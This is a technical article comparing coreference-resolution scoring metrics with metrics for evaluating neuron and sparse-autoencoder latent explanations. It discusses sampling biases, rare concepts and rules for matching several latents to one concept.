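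CEAF avoids the perfect scores, but both versions of it have drawbacks. When the key and the response have the same mentions, mention-based CEAF divides by the same number in both directions, so precision and recall are always equal. Both are 0.417 for the single entity and 0.25 for the singletons, which doesn't show whether the system merged too much or too little. Entity-based CEAF does distinguish the two errors, but in the opposite direction from B-cubed. The single entity has a recall of 0.196 and a precision of 0.588, because it matches one of the three key entities fairly well and leaves the other two unmatched. The singletons have a recall of 0.444 and a precision of 0.111. Someone used to B-cubed would probably think the single entity came from a system that was cautious about merging.

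### Explanations that fit too many inputs

A text explanation of a neuron or latent can also be too broad or too narrow. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE latents with their explanations, described one latent as web development instructions. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which proposes another way of writing explanations, reports that texts generated from that description did not activate the latent at all. Texts generated from the paper's own explanation, which names the Dart programming language and particular objects used in it, activated the latent strongly.

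The "pets" neuron from Oikarinen and colleagues shows why some scores miss such an error. The right concept is "pet", but precision gives the same score to "animal", which is too broad, and recall gives the same score to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. (Precision and recall are named here by the coreference convention, the reverse of the paper's.) Intersection over union (IoU), the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the concept divided by the number that do either, is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.50 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat". F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so it ranks concepts in the same order as IoU.

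Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests and applied them to 18 metrics. The Missing Labels Test takes the correct concept for a neuron and deletes half of its labels at random, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test doubles the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, to imitate one that is too broad. Either change should lower the score. The researchers rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1, ignored decreases smaller than 0.001, and recorded the share of neurons for which the score fell. A metric passes if this share is above 90% in both tests.

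They used real neurons in eight settings, including image classifiers, bird-recognition models and two sizes of GPT-2. They took the correct concept to be the predicted class for a neuron in a classifier's final layer, and the label with the highest IoU for a hidden neuron. They also simulated ideal neurons that are active on exactly the concept's inputs, using concepts that apply to anywhere from half of all inputs to one in 10,000.

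Correlation and cosine similarity use the full activations, while Spearman correlation uses only their ranks. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on positive and negative inputs. AUC is the chance that a random positive input ranks above a random negative one, and AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off changes. Balanced accuracy, AUC and AUPRC each come in two versions, which treat either the neuron's activity or the concept's labels as the truth. Mean activation difference compares the average activation on inputs with and without the concept. WPMI, or weighted pointwise mutual information, compares how well the concept fits the active inputs with how common it is overall.

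The table gives the percentage of cases in which the score fell, for real neurons and then for ideal ones.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 93.7 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 | Passes |
| Correlation | 99.4 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 / 100 | 99.3 / 100 | Passes |
| AUPRC, neuron as truth | 95.6 / 100 | 99.5 / 100 | Passes |
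| Precision | 98.7 / 100 | 0 / 0 | Favours broad concepts |
| Balanced accuracy, neuron as truth | 98.7 / 100 | 53.7 / 60.0 | Favours broad concepts |
| AUC, neuron as truth | 95.0 / 100 | 59.2 / 60.0 | Favours broad concepts |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8 / 100 | 60.3 / 43.6 | Favours broad concepts |
| Spearman, top-and-random sample | 80.0 / 100 | 59.8 / 19.7 | Favours broad concepts |
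| Recall | 45.7 / 0 | 99.8 / 100 | Favours narrow concepts |
| Balanced accuracy, concept as truth | 64.2 / 60.0 | 99.5 / 100 | Favours narrow concepts |
| AUC, concept as truth | 52.8 / 60.0 | 100 / 100 | Favours narrow concepts |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8 / 60.0 | 99.3 / 100 | Favours narrow concepts |
| Accuracy | 23.8 / 60.0 | 70.4 / 69.7 | Fails both |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1 / 67.2 | 49.2 / 44.1 | Fails both |
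| WPMI | 95.9 / 100 | 58.8 / 100 | Borderline |
| AUPRC, concept as truth | 99.2 / 100 | 95.6 / 89.5 | Borderline |

The metrics that pass do so on average, and F1 does badly in one setting. For the final layer of a network that classifies places, F1 fell for only 57% of neurons when half the labels were removed. This may be because of how F1 is calculated. If the cut-off for "active" is so strict that a neuron has far fewer active inputs than the concept has labels, the number of labels makes up most of F1's denominator. Removing half the labels then halves the numerator and nearly halves the denominator, so F1 hardly changes. F1 then behaves like recall, so it too favours narrow concepts.

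Random labels are also a crude stand-in for a concept like "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the Extra Labels Test on ImageNet with real categories, replacing each class with the smallest category above it in WordNet, a database of word meanings. They describe the results as essentially identical, and the same metrics passed, but some failures became milder. With the neuron as truth, AUC rose from 17% to 52% and balanced accuracy from 0% to 65%. A real category may be several times as large as the class it contains, which would make the extra labels easier to detect.

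### Rare concepts

Most of the failures occur because the concepts are rare. Suppose a concept occurs in 100 of 100,000 inputs and a neuron is active on exactly those 100. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron and the labels agree, is 1. Removing half the labels lowers accuracy only to 0.9995, and adding 100 wrong labels lowers it only to 0.999, but either change lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67. In general, accuracy falls by half the concept's frequency in the Missing Labels Test and by the whole frequency in the Extra Labels Test, so both losses approach zero as the concept becomes rarer, while F1 falls by a third at any frequency.

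This is the same weakness as the Rand index's, except that inputs lacking the concept take the place of pairs that don't corefer. Balanced accuracy is supposed to correct for it but does so in only one direction. When the neuron is taken as the truth, a wrong extra label counts as an error among the inactive inputs, which are so numerous that the average accuracy on them barely changes. BLANC's remedy would work better here. Averaging one F1 for the inputs with the concept and another for those without it would lower an ideal neuron's score by at least a sixth in either test.

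In the paper's plot of ideal neurons, the extra labels clearly change the scores of every metric except precision when the concept occurs in at least a tenth of inputs. SAE latents are rarely active that often, because training pushes them to be inactive on most inputs. The metrics that fail are therefore least reliable for the units researchers now most often want to explain.

### Judging an explanation by the strongest activations

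Precision is the worst of the 18 metrics at detecting explanations that are too broad, yet the most common type of human study measures it. Raters look at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and decide whether the explanation fits them. "Animal" fits every picture that activates the "pets" neuron, and the raters never see pictures of other animals, such as bears, that don't activate it. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses a language model as judge in the same way, sending GPT-4o only a latent's top-activating contexts and asking it for a description and a score. *DECODE* (2026) argues that active examples can't test whether an explanation is specific, so it adds randomly chosen inactive ones.

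But a few random examples don't help much. In 2023 OpenAI published explanations that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its explanation, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Half of the test passages were top-activating and half were random.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give a small example of an error that a sample of top and random passages can miss. A neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The sample has five top passages and five random ones. Wrongly including "2001" can lower the score only if "2001" appears in at least one of the random passages. If a share p of all passages contain it, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p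 when p is small. For a string found in one passage in a thousand, the sample would miss the error about 99.5% of the time.

The simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues, which used 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, agree closely with this reasoning. Doubling the number of inputs labelled with a concept mislabels a share of all inputs equal to the concept's frequency f, so the chance that the 25 random inputs include at least one mislabelled input is 1 − (1 − f)²⁵.

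| Share of inputs with the concept | Chance of drawing a wrong label | Runs in which the correlation fell |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Correlation itself is not at fault, since it passes both tests when the sample is uniform.

Huang and colleagues also audited OpenAI's explanations for 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the explanation. The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fitted their explanations (recall), and 50% of the strings that activated them fitted the explanations (precision). The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when explanations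 were paired with random neurons.

These explanations were often too broad, as expected from the argument about sampling, but they were too narrow at least as often. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI's sample emphasized the strongest activations. Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and OpenAI's score. That figure deserves less weight because all 300 neurons had OpenAI scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

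Mixing top and random passages can also give substantial credit to an explanation that correctly describes the kind of passage but doesn't say which words in it matter. Chen (2026) measured this effect on 400 of OpenAI's neurons in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. GPT-4's predictions had a mean correlation of 0.160 with the real activations, while a rule that predicts 1 for every token in the five top passages and 0 for every other token reached 0.227. GPT-4 was not told which passages were the top ones, so the result is not evidence that it took a shortcut. Chen recommends reporting the within-passage part of the correlation separately, but does not find that published rankings are wrong.

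There are two ways to repair the sample. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, still choose some inputs more often than others but weight each one to correct for this. A cheap image-text model first estimates how likely each picture is to contain the concept. Pictures with both a high estimate and a high activation are the most likely to be shown to human raters. In the final calculation, a picture that was ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling gets a tenth of the weight. This method reaches the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about one-thirtieth of the labels. Together with a better way of combining the raters' answers, it cut the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720.

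The other fix is to look for inputs that a broad explanation would get wrong. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each description on random inactive examples and on inactive examples where a latent with a similar dictionary vector is active. For a "pets" latent, these similar-latent examples might well include the bear.

Tests with generated text, by contrast, favour explanations that are too narrow. A program writes texts that fit the explanation and checks whether they activate the unit, which measures recall. *SAEExplainer* used such a test to show that "web development instructions" was too broad. But an explanation that covered only a small part of what activates the unit would score as well as a complete one. Huang and colleagues avoid this by combining generated sentences with strings from a corpus.

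### Neurons whose function is known

The ranking test that Oikarinen and colleagues ran on neurons of known function also shows whether these biases lead to wrong choices. Correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84 and F1 0.81. Precision averaged 0.67, and correlation on a top-and-random sample averaged 0.66.

For 1,000 neurons that each predict one ImageNet class, precision scored 0.9989 when only those classes were candidates. When the researchers added 400 broader categories, with a neuron for each, precision fell to 0.0832. Correlation on a top-and-random sample fell from 0.9993 to 0.4365, while F1 fell only to 0.88 and ordinary correlation to 0.94. A preference for broad concepts does no harm when no candidate contains another, but it can with text explanations, because a broader phrase is always available.

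Passing the label tests does not guarantee that a metric will do well here. Recall fails the Missing Labels Test, yet it averaged 0.80, almost the same as F1's 0.81. Cosine similarity passes but depends on a neuron's average activation. Adding 1 to every activation in a bird-recognition model reduced the metric's score from 0.90 to 0.04, although the next layer could cancel such a shift. Oikarinen and colleagues prefer correlation, which is cosine similarity after subtracting the averages.

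They describe their label tests as necessary but not sufficient. They also warn that most of the neurons with known functions are in final layers and may differ from hidden neurons. They say that perhaps the biggest limitation is that the framework covers only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron then affects the network's output. They concede that precision is popular for a practical reason, since it requires labels only for the active inputs.

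### Which side is too broad

In coreference, the response becomes too large when a system merges entities, yet MUC hardly lowers the system's score. In the tests on neurons, the activity stays the same and the concept grows, so the excess is in the key. A single large entity therefore has perfect recall, while the concept "animal" has perfect precision.

The difference depends partly on what one counts as the output. Oikarinen and colleagues count the explanation, so a program that writes "animal" for a "pets" neuron has produced an answer, much as a coreference system does. In both fields, scoring by recall alone then rewards answers that are too broad. Klotz and colleagues instead score latents against a fixed set of labels, so the concept cannot be broadened. The trivial answer is then a latent that is active on every input, which has a recall of 1 for every concept. For circuits, the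 trivial answer is the whole model.

The bias recurs in the neuron metrics, but for a different reason. MUC combines precision and recall and still favours large entities, because it penalises a merger by one link regardless of how many mentions the merger joins. F1 for a latent does reflect the size of the error, since an explanation that fits twice as many inputs as it should has its recall cut in half. Among the neuron metrics, accuracy and AUC come closest to MUC's fault because they penalise such an explanation too little. Their penalty is small because the concept is rare, and it would be adequate for a common one, whereas MUC's penalty for merging two entities is one link however common or rare their mentions are.

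## Matching one latent or several to a concept

CEAF matches system entities to key entities one-to-one, so a merged entity can't earn credit for several key entities. Luo claims that this rule makes the metric impossible to cheat, because producing too many entities lowers precision and producing too few lowers recall.

The rule also limits each key entity to one partner in the response. According to Moosavi and Strube, Denis and Baldridge (2009) objected in *Global joint models for coreference resolution and named entity classification* that CEAF therefore ignores every correct decision in a response entity that has no partner.

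### A correct half that lowers the score

Moosavi and Strube illustrate the problem with a passage from the CoNLL 2012 data about a government that has executed a man. Eight mentions refer to the government: "the American administration", "it" three times, "they" twice, "them" and "their". One response finds all eight but doesn't connect the singular mentions with the plural ones, so it contains two entities of four mentions each. Another response contains the four singular mentions and leaves out the rest. These are the F1 scores:

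| Metric | Both halves, as two entities | One half only |
|---|---|---|
| MUC | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| B-cubed | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| CEAF, mention-based | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| CEAF, entity-based | 0.44 | 0.67 |

The response with both halves lacks a single link, and MUC and B-cubed rank it well above the other. CEAF reverses the order. It matches the key entity with one of the halves, so mention-based recall is 4/8 for either response. The other half has no partner, but its four mentions still count in the denominator of precision, which drops from 4/4 to 4/8. Finding four more correct mentions therefore lowers the score. (MUC and entity-based CEAF, which are furthest apart here, were also the two metrics that agreed least about the CoNLL systems, according to Holen (2013), in *Critical Reflections on Evaluation Practices in Coreference Resolution*.)

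The reversal depends on the weaker response omitting four mentions. If it listed them as singletons instead, as an entity resolution program has to do with records it can't match, mention-based CEAF would give both responses 0.50. Entity-based CEAF would give the two halves 0.44 and the weaker response 0.22.

CEAF's heavy penalty for splits also suits some purposes. A census that splits one student's records into two people counts someone who doesn't exist, even if both sets of records are internally correct. For a program that extracts facts about the American administration, however, two correct halves of a split entity are more useful than one.

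Luo argues for the one-to-one rule because it prevents double credit, which occurs when one response entity is matched to several key entities. The objection to the rule concerns the reverse case, where several response entities fall inside one key entity and only one of them earns credit. A scorer could forbid double credit and still accept several pieces of one key entity, but it would then need a penalty for splitting. Without that penalty, a system that left all twelve of Luo's mentions as singletons would get full marks, because each singleton lies entirely inside a key entity.

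### Two latents for one concept

Suppose a concept occurs in eight test inputs. One latent is active on only four of them, and a second latent is active on only the other four. Each latent has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Scoring only the best single latent gives 0.67 whether or not the other latent exists. Joining the two by OR, so that the concept counts as detected when either latent is active, gives an F1 of 1.0.

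The best-latent score fails less severely than CEAF because the additional latent neither raises nor lowers the score. It would lower the score only if the scorer counted unmatched latents as errors. That would be hard to justify for an SAE, which may have thousands of latents, many of them tracking things nobody has labeled.

Klotz and colleagues list three known causes of poor matches between latents and concepts. One is feature splitting, in which a concept is spread over several latents, as in the example. Another is feature absorption, described by Chanin and colleagues in 2024, in which a general latent stays inactive on some instances of its concept and more specialised latents activate instead. A "bird" latent might be active on every bird except penguins, which activate only a "penguin" latent.

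The SAE's training objective plausibly explains absorption. An SAE can reconstruct a picture of a penguin with two active latents, "bird" and "penguin". But if the dictionary vector for "penguin" already includes what penguins share with other birds, the "penguin" latent is enough, and training favours this sparser solution. Matryoshka SAEs, a design from 2025, may counteract this. They learn nested dictionaries and are also trained to reconstruct the input using only the smaller ones, where a specialised latent found only in a larger dictionary can't substitute for a general latent.

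Absorption is easy to miss in a best-latent score. If 10 of 100 bird pictures show penguins and the "bird" latent is active on exactly the other 90, its F1 is 0.95, even though it would miss every penguin if used to detect birds.

The third cause is composition, in which concepts that tend to occur together merge into one latent. Joining latents by OR can't repair this, because OR can't remove inputs from a match.

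For the same reason, OR doesn't solve one of the problems Klotz and colleagues use to motivate it. In their example, an SAE splits "striped belly" into a latent for stripes and a latent for the belly region. They say the two together fully encode the attribute, which is true if the scorer requires both to be active. Suppose the stripe latent is active on 40 pictures, the belly latent on 50, and both on the 20 pictures with striped bellies. The stripe latent alone has an F1 of 0.67. Joining the latents with OR covers 70 pictures, including ones with striped wings or plain bellies, and lowers F1 to 0.44. Joining them with AND would raise it to 1.0. OR works when each latent covers some of the concept's inputs, as in absorption or the example with two halves, but it fails when each latent detects only one of the properties the concept requires.

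### Rules for pairing latents with concepts

The simplest rule matches each concept to the latent with the highest F1 for it. Klotz and colleagues call this one-to-one matching, but point out that the same latent can be the best match for several concepts. The rule is therefore not one-to-one in Luo's sense, and it allows the double credit that CEAF was meant to prevent. In the bird dataset that Klotz and colleagues use, an average picture has about 32 of 312 attributes. A latent active on every picture could be the match for all 312 and would have an average F1 of up to 0.19.

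With artificial data, researchers know the true features as directions in the model's activation space, so they can compare them with the SAE's dictionary vectors. The cosine similarity of a feature f and a dictionary vector d is f·d/(|f||d|), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Maximum cosine similarity takes the highest value for each true feature and averages these values. This rule also lets one vector match several features, so a vector midway between two perpendicular features scores 0.71 for both. The metric doesn't measure when a latent is active, so a "bird" latent with exactly the right vector would score 1 even if absorption kept it inactive on penguins.

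Hungarian matching, another name for the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm that CEAF uses, enforces a strict one-to-one rule. The scorer calculates the correlation between every true feature and every latent, finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total, and divides that total by the number of true features to get the mean correlation coefficient. This is CEAF's recall with correlation as the measure of similarity. It has no counterpart to CEAF's precision, so unmatched latents don't lower the score.

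The table shows the results of applying several rules to two concepts, which occur in eight inputs each and never together. Every rule uses F1 to measure similarity, so that the rules can be compared. For each concept, one SAE has a latent for half of it, and another has a latent for each half. A third SAE has one latent that is active on all sixteen inputs.

| Rule | One half of each concept | Both halves of each concept | One latent for both concepts |
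|---|---|---|---|
| Best latent for each concept | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One-to-one, averaged over concepts | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| One-to-one, with CEAF's precision | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Any latents, joined by OR | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Joined by OR, each latent used for one concept only | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The best-latent rule can't distinguish between the three SAEs. The rule in the last row meets both objections from coreference because it accepts several latents for a concept but never credits the same latent twice.

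The rule against reuse suits coreference better than it suits SAEs. Key entities never overlap, so a response entity that matches two of them must contain an error. But concepts can overlap. A "penguin" latent rightly belongs in the match for both "bird" and "penguin", and Klotz and colleagues suggest that "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may share a latent for "yellow". A ban on reuse would penalise these latents along with those that mix unrelated things, so the rule is safe only if the concepts in the test exclude one another.

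### Building a coalition

Klotz and colleagues call a group of latents matched to a concept a coalition, and their method for finding one is fully-binary matching pursuit. It begins with the list of inputs that carry the concept and repeats these steps:

1. Find the latent whose active inputs best match the concept's inputs that remain uncovered.
2. Add it to the coalition by OR, and remove the inputs it covers from the list.
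3. Stop if the latest addition has not raised the coalition's F1 against the full set of labels, and discard that addition.

The search also stops when the coalition reaches a maximum size, normally three. It doesn't try every combination, so it can miss the best one.

To choose each latent, the preferred version uses F₀.₅, a variant of F1 that favours precision. The general formula is

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R),

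and a β below 1 gives precision more weight. The reason is again that OR can't remove inputs. Return to the concept with eight inputs and its two half-latents, and add a broad latent that is active on all eight inputs and on four others. The broad latent has an F1 of 0.80, against 0.67 for each half, so a search by F1 chooses it and is then stuck at 0.80. Its F₀.₅ is only 0.71, against 0.83 for each half. A search by F₀.₅ therefore chooses one half, adds the other and reaches 1.0.

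Coalitions match a concept much better when their latents are chosen to complement one another. The latents that individually match the concept best tend to cover the same inputs. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 latents, the score from picking the best individual matches fell to 0.16 with coalitions of ten, while the score from matching pursuit, which picks complementary latents, stayed at 0.40. With 256 latents, the scores were 0.08 and 0.34.

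Klotz and colleagues tested their method on pictures of birds and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, using four SAE designs and between 128 and 4,096 latents. Coalitions of up to three latents consistently scored higher than the best single latent.

Part of that advantage is guaranteed. If the search uses F1, it begins with the best single latent and adds others only when they raise the score, so the result can't be lower. Better evidence is that coalitions still outscored single latents after Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE matched by the same method. But the coalitions scored well below simple classifiers trained separately for each attribute on the image models' outputs. The outputs therefore contain information about the attributes that small groups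 of latents don't recover.

### Larger dictionaries and edited pictures

Klotz and colleagues report the difference between the matching scores of trained and untrained SAEs, because a larger dictionary offers more chances of a lucky match. There are 341,376 ways to choose three latents from 128, and about 11 billion ways to choose three from 4,096. In their tests, the untrained SAE's score rose steadily with dictionary size for both datasets and both image models.

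In the test with edited pictures, an image generator replaces one attribute of a bird with another or removes one kind of object from a scene. A coalition's change is +1 if it becomes active after the edit, −1 if it becomes inactive and 0 if it stays the same. The coalition matched to an added attribute should become active, and the one matched to a removed attribute should become inactive. TAPAScore is the average change for added attributes minus the average change for removed ones. Its maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where the edits only remove things.

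The generator's mistakes limit the precision of this test. People checked all 2,534 pairs of scenes that Klotz and colleagues kept from the 9,000 generated. But people checked only the bird pairs that a classifier had flagged. In a later blind check, they rejected about 11% of a sample of the unflagged bird pairs.

For the birds, using CLIP and allowing coalitions of up to three, the two scores changed with dictionary size as follows:

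| SAE design | Matching score, after subtraction | Response to edits |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Highest at 512 latents | Closely follows the matching score |
| Matryoshka | Highest at 256 | Closely follows the matching score |
| TopK | Rises to 2,048, then drops | Peaks early, then falls sharply |
| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | Fluctuates around a stable level |

On the everyday scenes, the matching score rose with dictionary size for all four designs and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that size, the response to edits declined for BatchTopK and TopK, while for JumpReLU it declined only at 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to 2,048 latents, although their scores were lower overall.

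The corrected matching score can rise while the matched latents respond less to the attribute itself. One likely reason is that the subtraction corrects only for chance matches that an untrained SAE would also produce. A large trained dictionary may contain latents for things that regularly accompany the attribute. Klotz and colleagues found one when they looked for a "sports ball" latent in a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents. The four pictures that most strongly activated the matched latent all involved tennis, but one had no visible ball. Such a latent would match the labels quite well and might stay active after someone edited out the ball.

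Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, which their results support well for TopK SAEs on CLIP but less well as a general rule. With DINOv2 the declines were mostly milder, and Matryoshka SAEs trained on the birds responded best to edits at the largest sizes. The matching score also does not reliably predict the response to edits. Across designs and sizes, the two correlated positively for the birds, but for the scenes the correlation was near zero with coalitions and negative with single latents.

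A coalition could also do well in the editing test by responding to almost any change. Klotz and colleagues therefore measured how often coalitions switched on or off when the edit did not change their attribute. The average was 12% for scenes and 21% for birds. They describe both rates as low, but a false response in about one case in five is not negligible.

### What an extra latent should cost

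In matching pursuit, an additional latent only has to raise F1, so in the example with eight inputs, two half-latents get the same 1.0 as one perfect latent. With a limit of twenty latents instead of three, half of the 312 bird attributes used up to five, and a few used more than ten. Klotz and colleagues say that coalitions of more than ten start to compromise interpretability, and that the SAE has probably not learned such attributes properly. Their score reflects this judgement only through the limit on coalition size.

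Coreference metrics suggest several possible penalties for splitting. The table shows the F1 of a response whose only error is to split a single eight-mention entity into pieces. Moosavi and Strube's LEA metric gives each entity credit for the share of its links that the response preserves, and weights that credit by the entity's size.

| Pieces | MUC | B-cubed | LEA | CEAF, mention-based | CEAF, entity-based | Joined by OR |
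|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 2, 2, 2 and 2 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

B-cubed and LEA, unlike MUC, penalise an even split more than a lopsided one. This seems right for latents too, since a general latent that misses a few cases of a concept is closer to a single latent for that concept than two latents that each cover half of it. CEAF credits only the largest piece, and its entity-based version also counts every other piece as a wrong entity.

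Moosavi and Strube found that the metrics disagree on harder comparisons. They took an artificial set of 17 entities and split one at a time. CEAF and LEA gave a lower score to splitting an entity of ten mentions into five, three and two than to splitting an entity of twenty into sixteen and four. B-cubed ranked the two splits in the opposite order. The differences are small, however. B-cubed's total recall credit falls by 6.2 mentions for the first split and 6.4 for the second. Moosavi and Strube add that even people would find such cases hard to rank.

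The right penalty for using several latents depends on what they are used for. A monitor that raises an alarm when a concept appears can track three latents as easily as one, so the OR score is close to what its users need. If a researcher claims that a model has a single feature for the concept, the best-latent score is more relevant. Reporting both would show how much of the match depends on combining latents. In the example with eight inputs, the best-latent score would be 0.67 and the OR score 1.0. For a concept with one perfect latent, both would be 1.0.

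A fixed penalty for each latent would still leave larger dictionaries with an advantage, because they have more latents to choose from. One possible remedy is to admit a latent only if it shortens the description of the labels by more bits than it takes to identify that latent. Identifying one latent among L takes log₂ L bits, which is 7 bits for 128 latents and 12 for 4,096. None of the metrics discussed here works this way, and the rule would need enough labelled examples of rare concepts for even one latent to qualify.

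### Scoring groups that overlap

These rules all score one concept at a time or pair concepts with latents. Another approach is to keep the collections whole and change the metric so that groups may overlap. Amigó and colleagues did this for B-cubed in 2009. Their extended version looks at pairs of items and counts how many groups the two items share on each side. If two inputs share s active latents and t concepts, then

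precision = min(s, t)/s

recall = min(s, t)/t

For each input, the scorer averages precision over the pairs that share at least one latent and recall over the pairs that share at least one concept. It then averages each result over all inputs.

If two pictures both fit the concepts "bird" and "striped" but share only one active latent, precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. If they share three active latents, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. Duplicate latents therefore lower precision, which is a form of the penalty that matching pursuit lacks. Absorption lowers recall, because a penguin and a sparrow share the concept "bird" but not the "bird" latent.

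However, the formula compares only the number of shared groups. If the two striped birds share a latent for grass and a latent for sky, s and t are both 2 and the pair gets the full score. Other pairs, such as two pictures of grass and sky without a bird, would usually reveal the error.

Missing labels are a more serious obstacle for SAEs. Most of the SAEs that Klotz and colleagues trained had about 32 latents active on each picture, while an everyday scene may have labels for only a few objects. Two scenes could easily share more latents than labelled concepts, which would lower precision even if every latent tracked something real. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of their unmatched latents represent backgrounds or low-level visual properties. Extended B-cubed would count these as errors, so only its recall is very useful when labels are sparse.

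Coreference has its own cases that don't fit a partition. *Scoring Coreference Chains with Split-Antecedent Anaphors* (Paun, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives this example: "John met Mary. He greeted her. They went to the movies." The word "They" refers to John and Mary together, so it belongs neither with "John" and "He" nor with "Mary" and "her". Such mentions are not always rare, and in a corpus of dialogue from the television series *Friends*, 9% of mentions refer back to more than one entity. The standard scorer can't evaluate them, and OntoNotes marks a plural mention only if a single phrase introduced the whole group.

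Paun and colleagues treat the pair as a new entity made up of existing ones, and extend MUC, B-cubed, CEAF, BLANC and LEA to score it. Earlier proposals covered only plurals in isolation, extended only one metric or substantially redefined what a chain of mentions is. A 2021 competition on dialogue used the new method both for plurals and for words such as "that" when they refer to a plan set out over several utterances.

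A coalition of latents resembles John and Mary in that the answer is a set of items from the response. The resemblance is closest when an SAE has split a concept into kinds, such as "bird" into "penguin" and "other birds", because the concept is then the sum of its parts. It doesn't extend to "yellow head", which requires "yellow" and "head" to apply at once. A scorer that adapted the method to latents would need to specify whether each combination means OR or AND.

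## Credit for the easy part of the task

A coreference system has to find the mentions in a text before it can group them. B-cubed, CEAF and BLANC can all give credit for a mention that a system found but grouped entirely wrongly. Moosavi and Strube call this the mention identification effect. It can be large enough that adding errors to a system's output raises its score.

### Deleting errors and adding them

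Moosavi and Strube took a leading 2015 resolver's output on the CoNLL 2012 English test set and altered it in ways that clearly make it better or worse. To improve it, they deleted 1,075 mentions that were in the key but had no correct link in the response. This removes only wrong links, so precision should rise and recall should stay the same. To make the output worse, they took key mentions that the resolver had missed and joined them in 1,350 pairs that don't corefer. They also describe a version that groups the missed mentions into 283 larger entities, which are also all wrong. The table gives F1 scores.

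| Response | MUC | B-cubed | CEAF, entity-based | BLANC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 72.60 | 60.52 | 57.05 | 61.31 |
| 1,075 wrongly resolved mentions deleted | 75.24 | 60.67 | 53.27 | 59.25 |
| 1,350 wrong pairs added | 69.38 | 62.21 | 58.35 | 67.68 |
| 283 larger wrong entities added | 71.90 | 64.60 | 56.51 | 67.87 |

Only MUC changes in the right direction every time. Entity-based CEAF falls by almost four points when the errors disappear, and BLANC gains more than six points from pairs that are all wrong.

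The last row should be read with caution, because its scores don't fit its description. The drop in MUC precision from 76.23% to 74.70% corresponds to about 283 additional links, while the precision and recall of entity-based CEAF imply about 2,430 additional entities. Together they fit a response with 283 wrong pairs and more than 2,100 singletons. If the roughly 2,700 added mentions had all been in 283 entities, B-cubed would have fallen slightly, to about 59.7. The same check on the row for wrong pairs gives 1,350 links and 1,350 entities, exactly as described, so its rise in B-cubed from 60.52 to 62.21 is better evidence than the last row's rise to 64.60.

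### Where the credit comes from

B-cubed counts the mention itself in the overlap between its key entity and its response entity. A mention with only wrong partners therefore still gets a recall of 1/|K(m)| and a precision of 1/|R(m)|. A missed mention gets zero recall, so joining it to anything raises recall. In the experiment with wrong pairs, B-cubed recall rose from 55.83% to 60.53%. Precision fell only from 66.07% to 63.98%, because each mention in a wrong pair still has a precision of 1/2.

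Both versions of CEAF measure similarity by shared mentions, so a response entity with one right mention can earn credit if it is aligned with a key entity. An incorrect two-mention response entity that shares one mention with a two-mention key entity has a φ₄ similarity of 2·1/(2 + 2) = 0.5. Deleting the shared mention leaves the response entity with no similarity to any key entity, but it still counts in the denominator of precision. Judging from the published scores, deleting the 1,075 mentions eliminated only about 55 response entities, which explains why CEAF precision fell along with recall.

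BLANC is the most sensitive because it also counts pairs of mentions that the key and the response both keep apart. If a response already contains 50 key mentions, adding one more creates 50 new pairs. Most of these pairs will be correctly kept apart, however badly the system has grouped the new mention.

MUC avoids this problem because it treats a missed mention the same as a mention with only wrong partners. In both cases, the mention counts as a separate piece of its key entity, so MUC recall is 69.31% for all four responses. A wholly wrong entity of n mentions adds n − n = 0 to the numerator of precision and n − 1 to the denominator.

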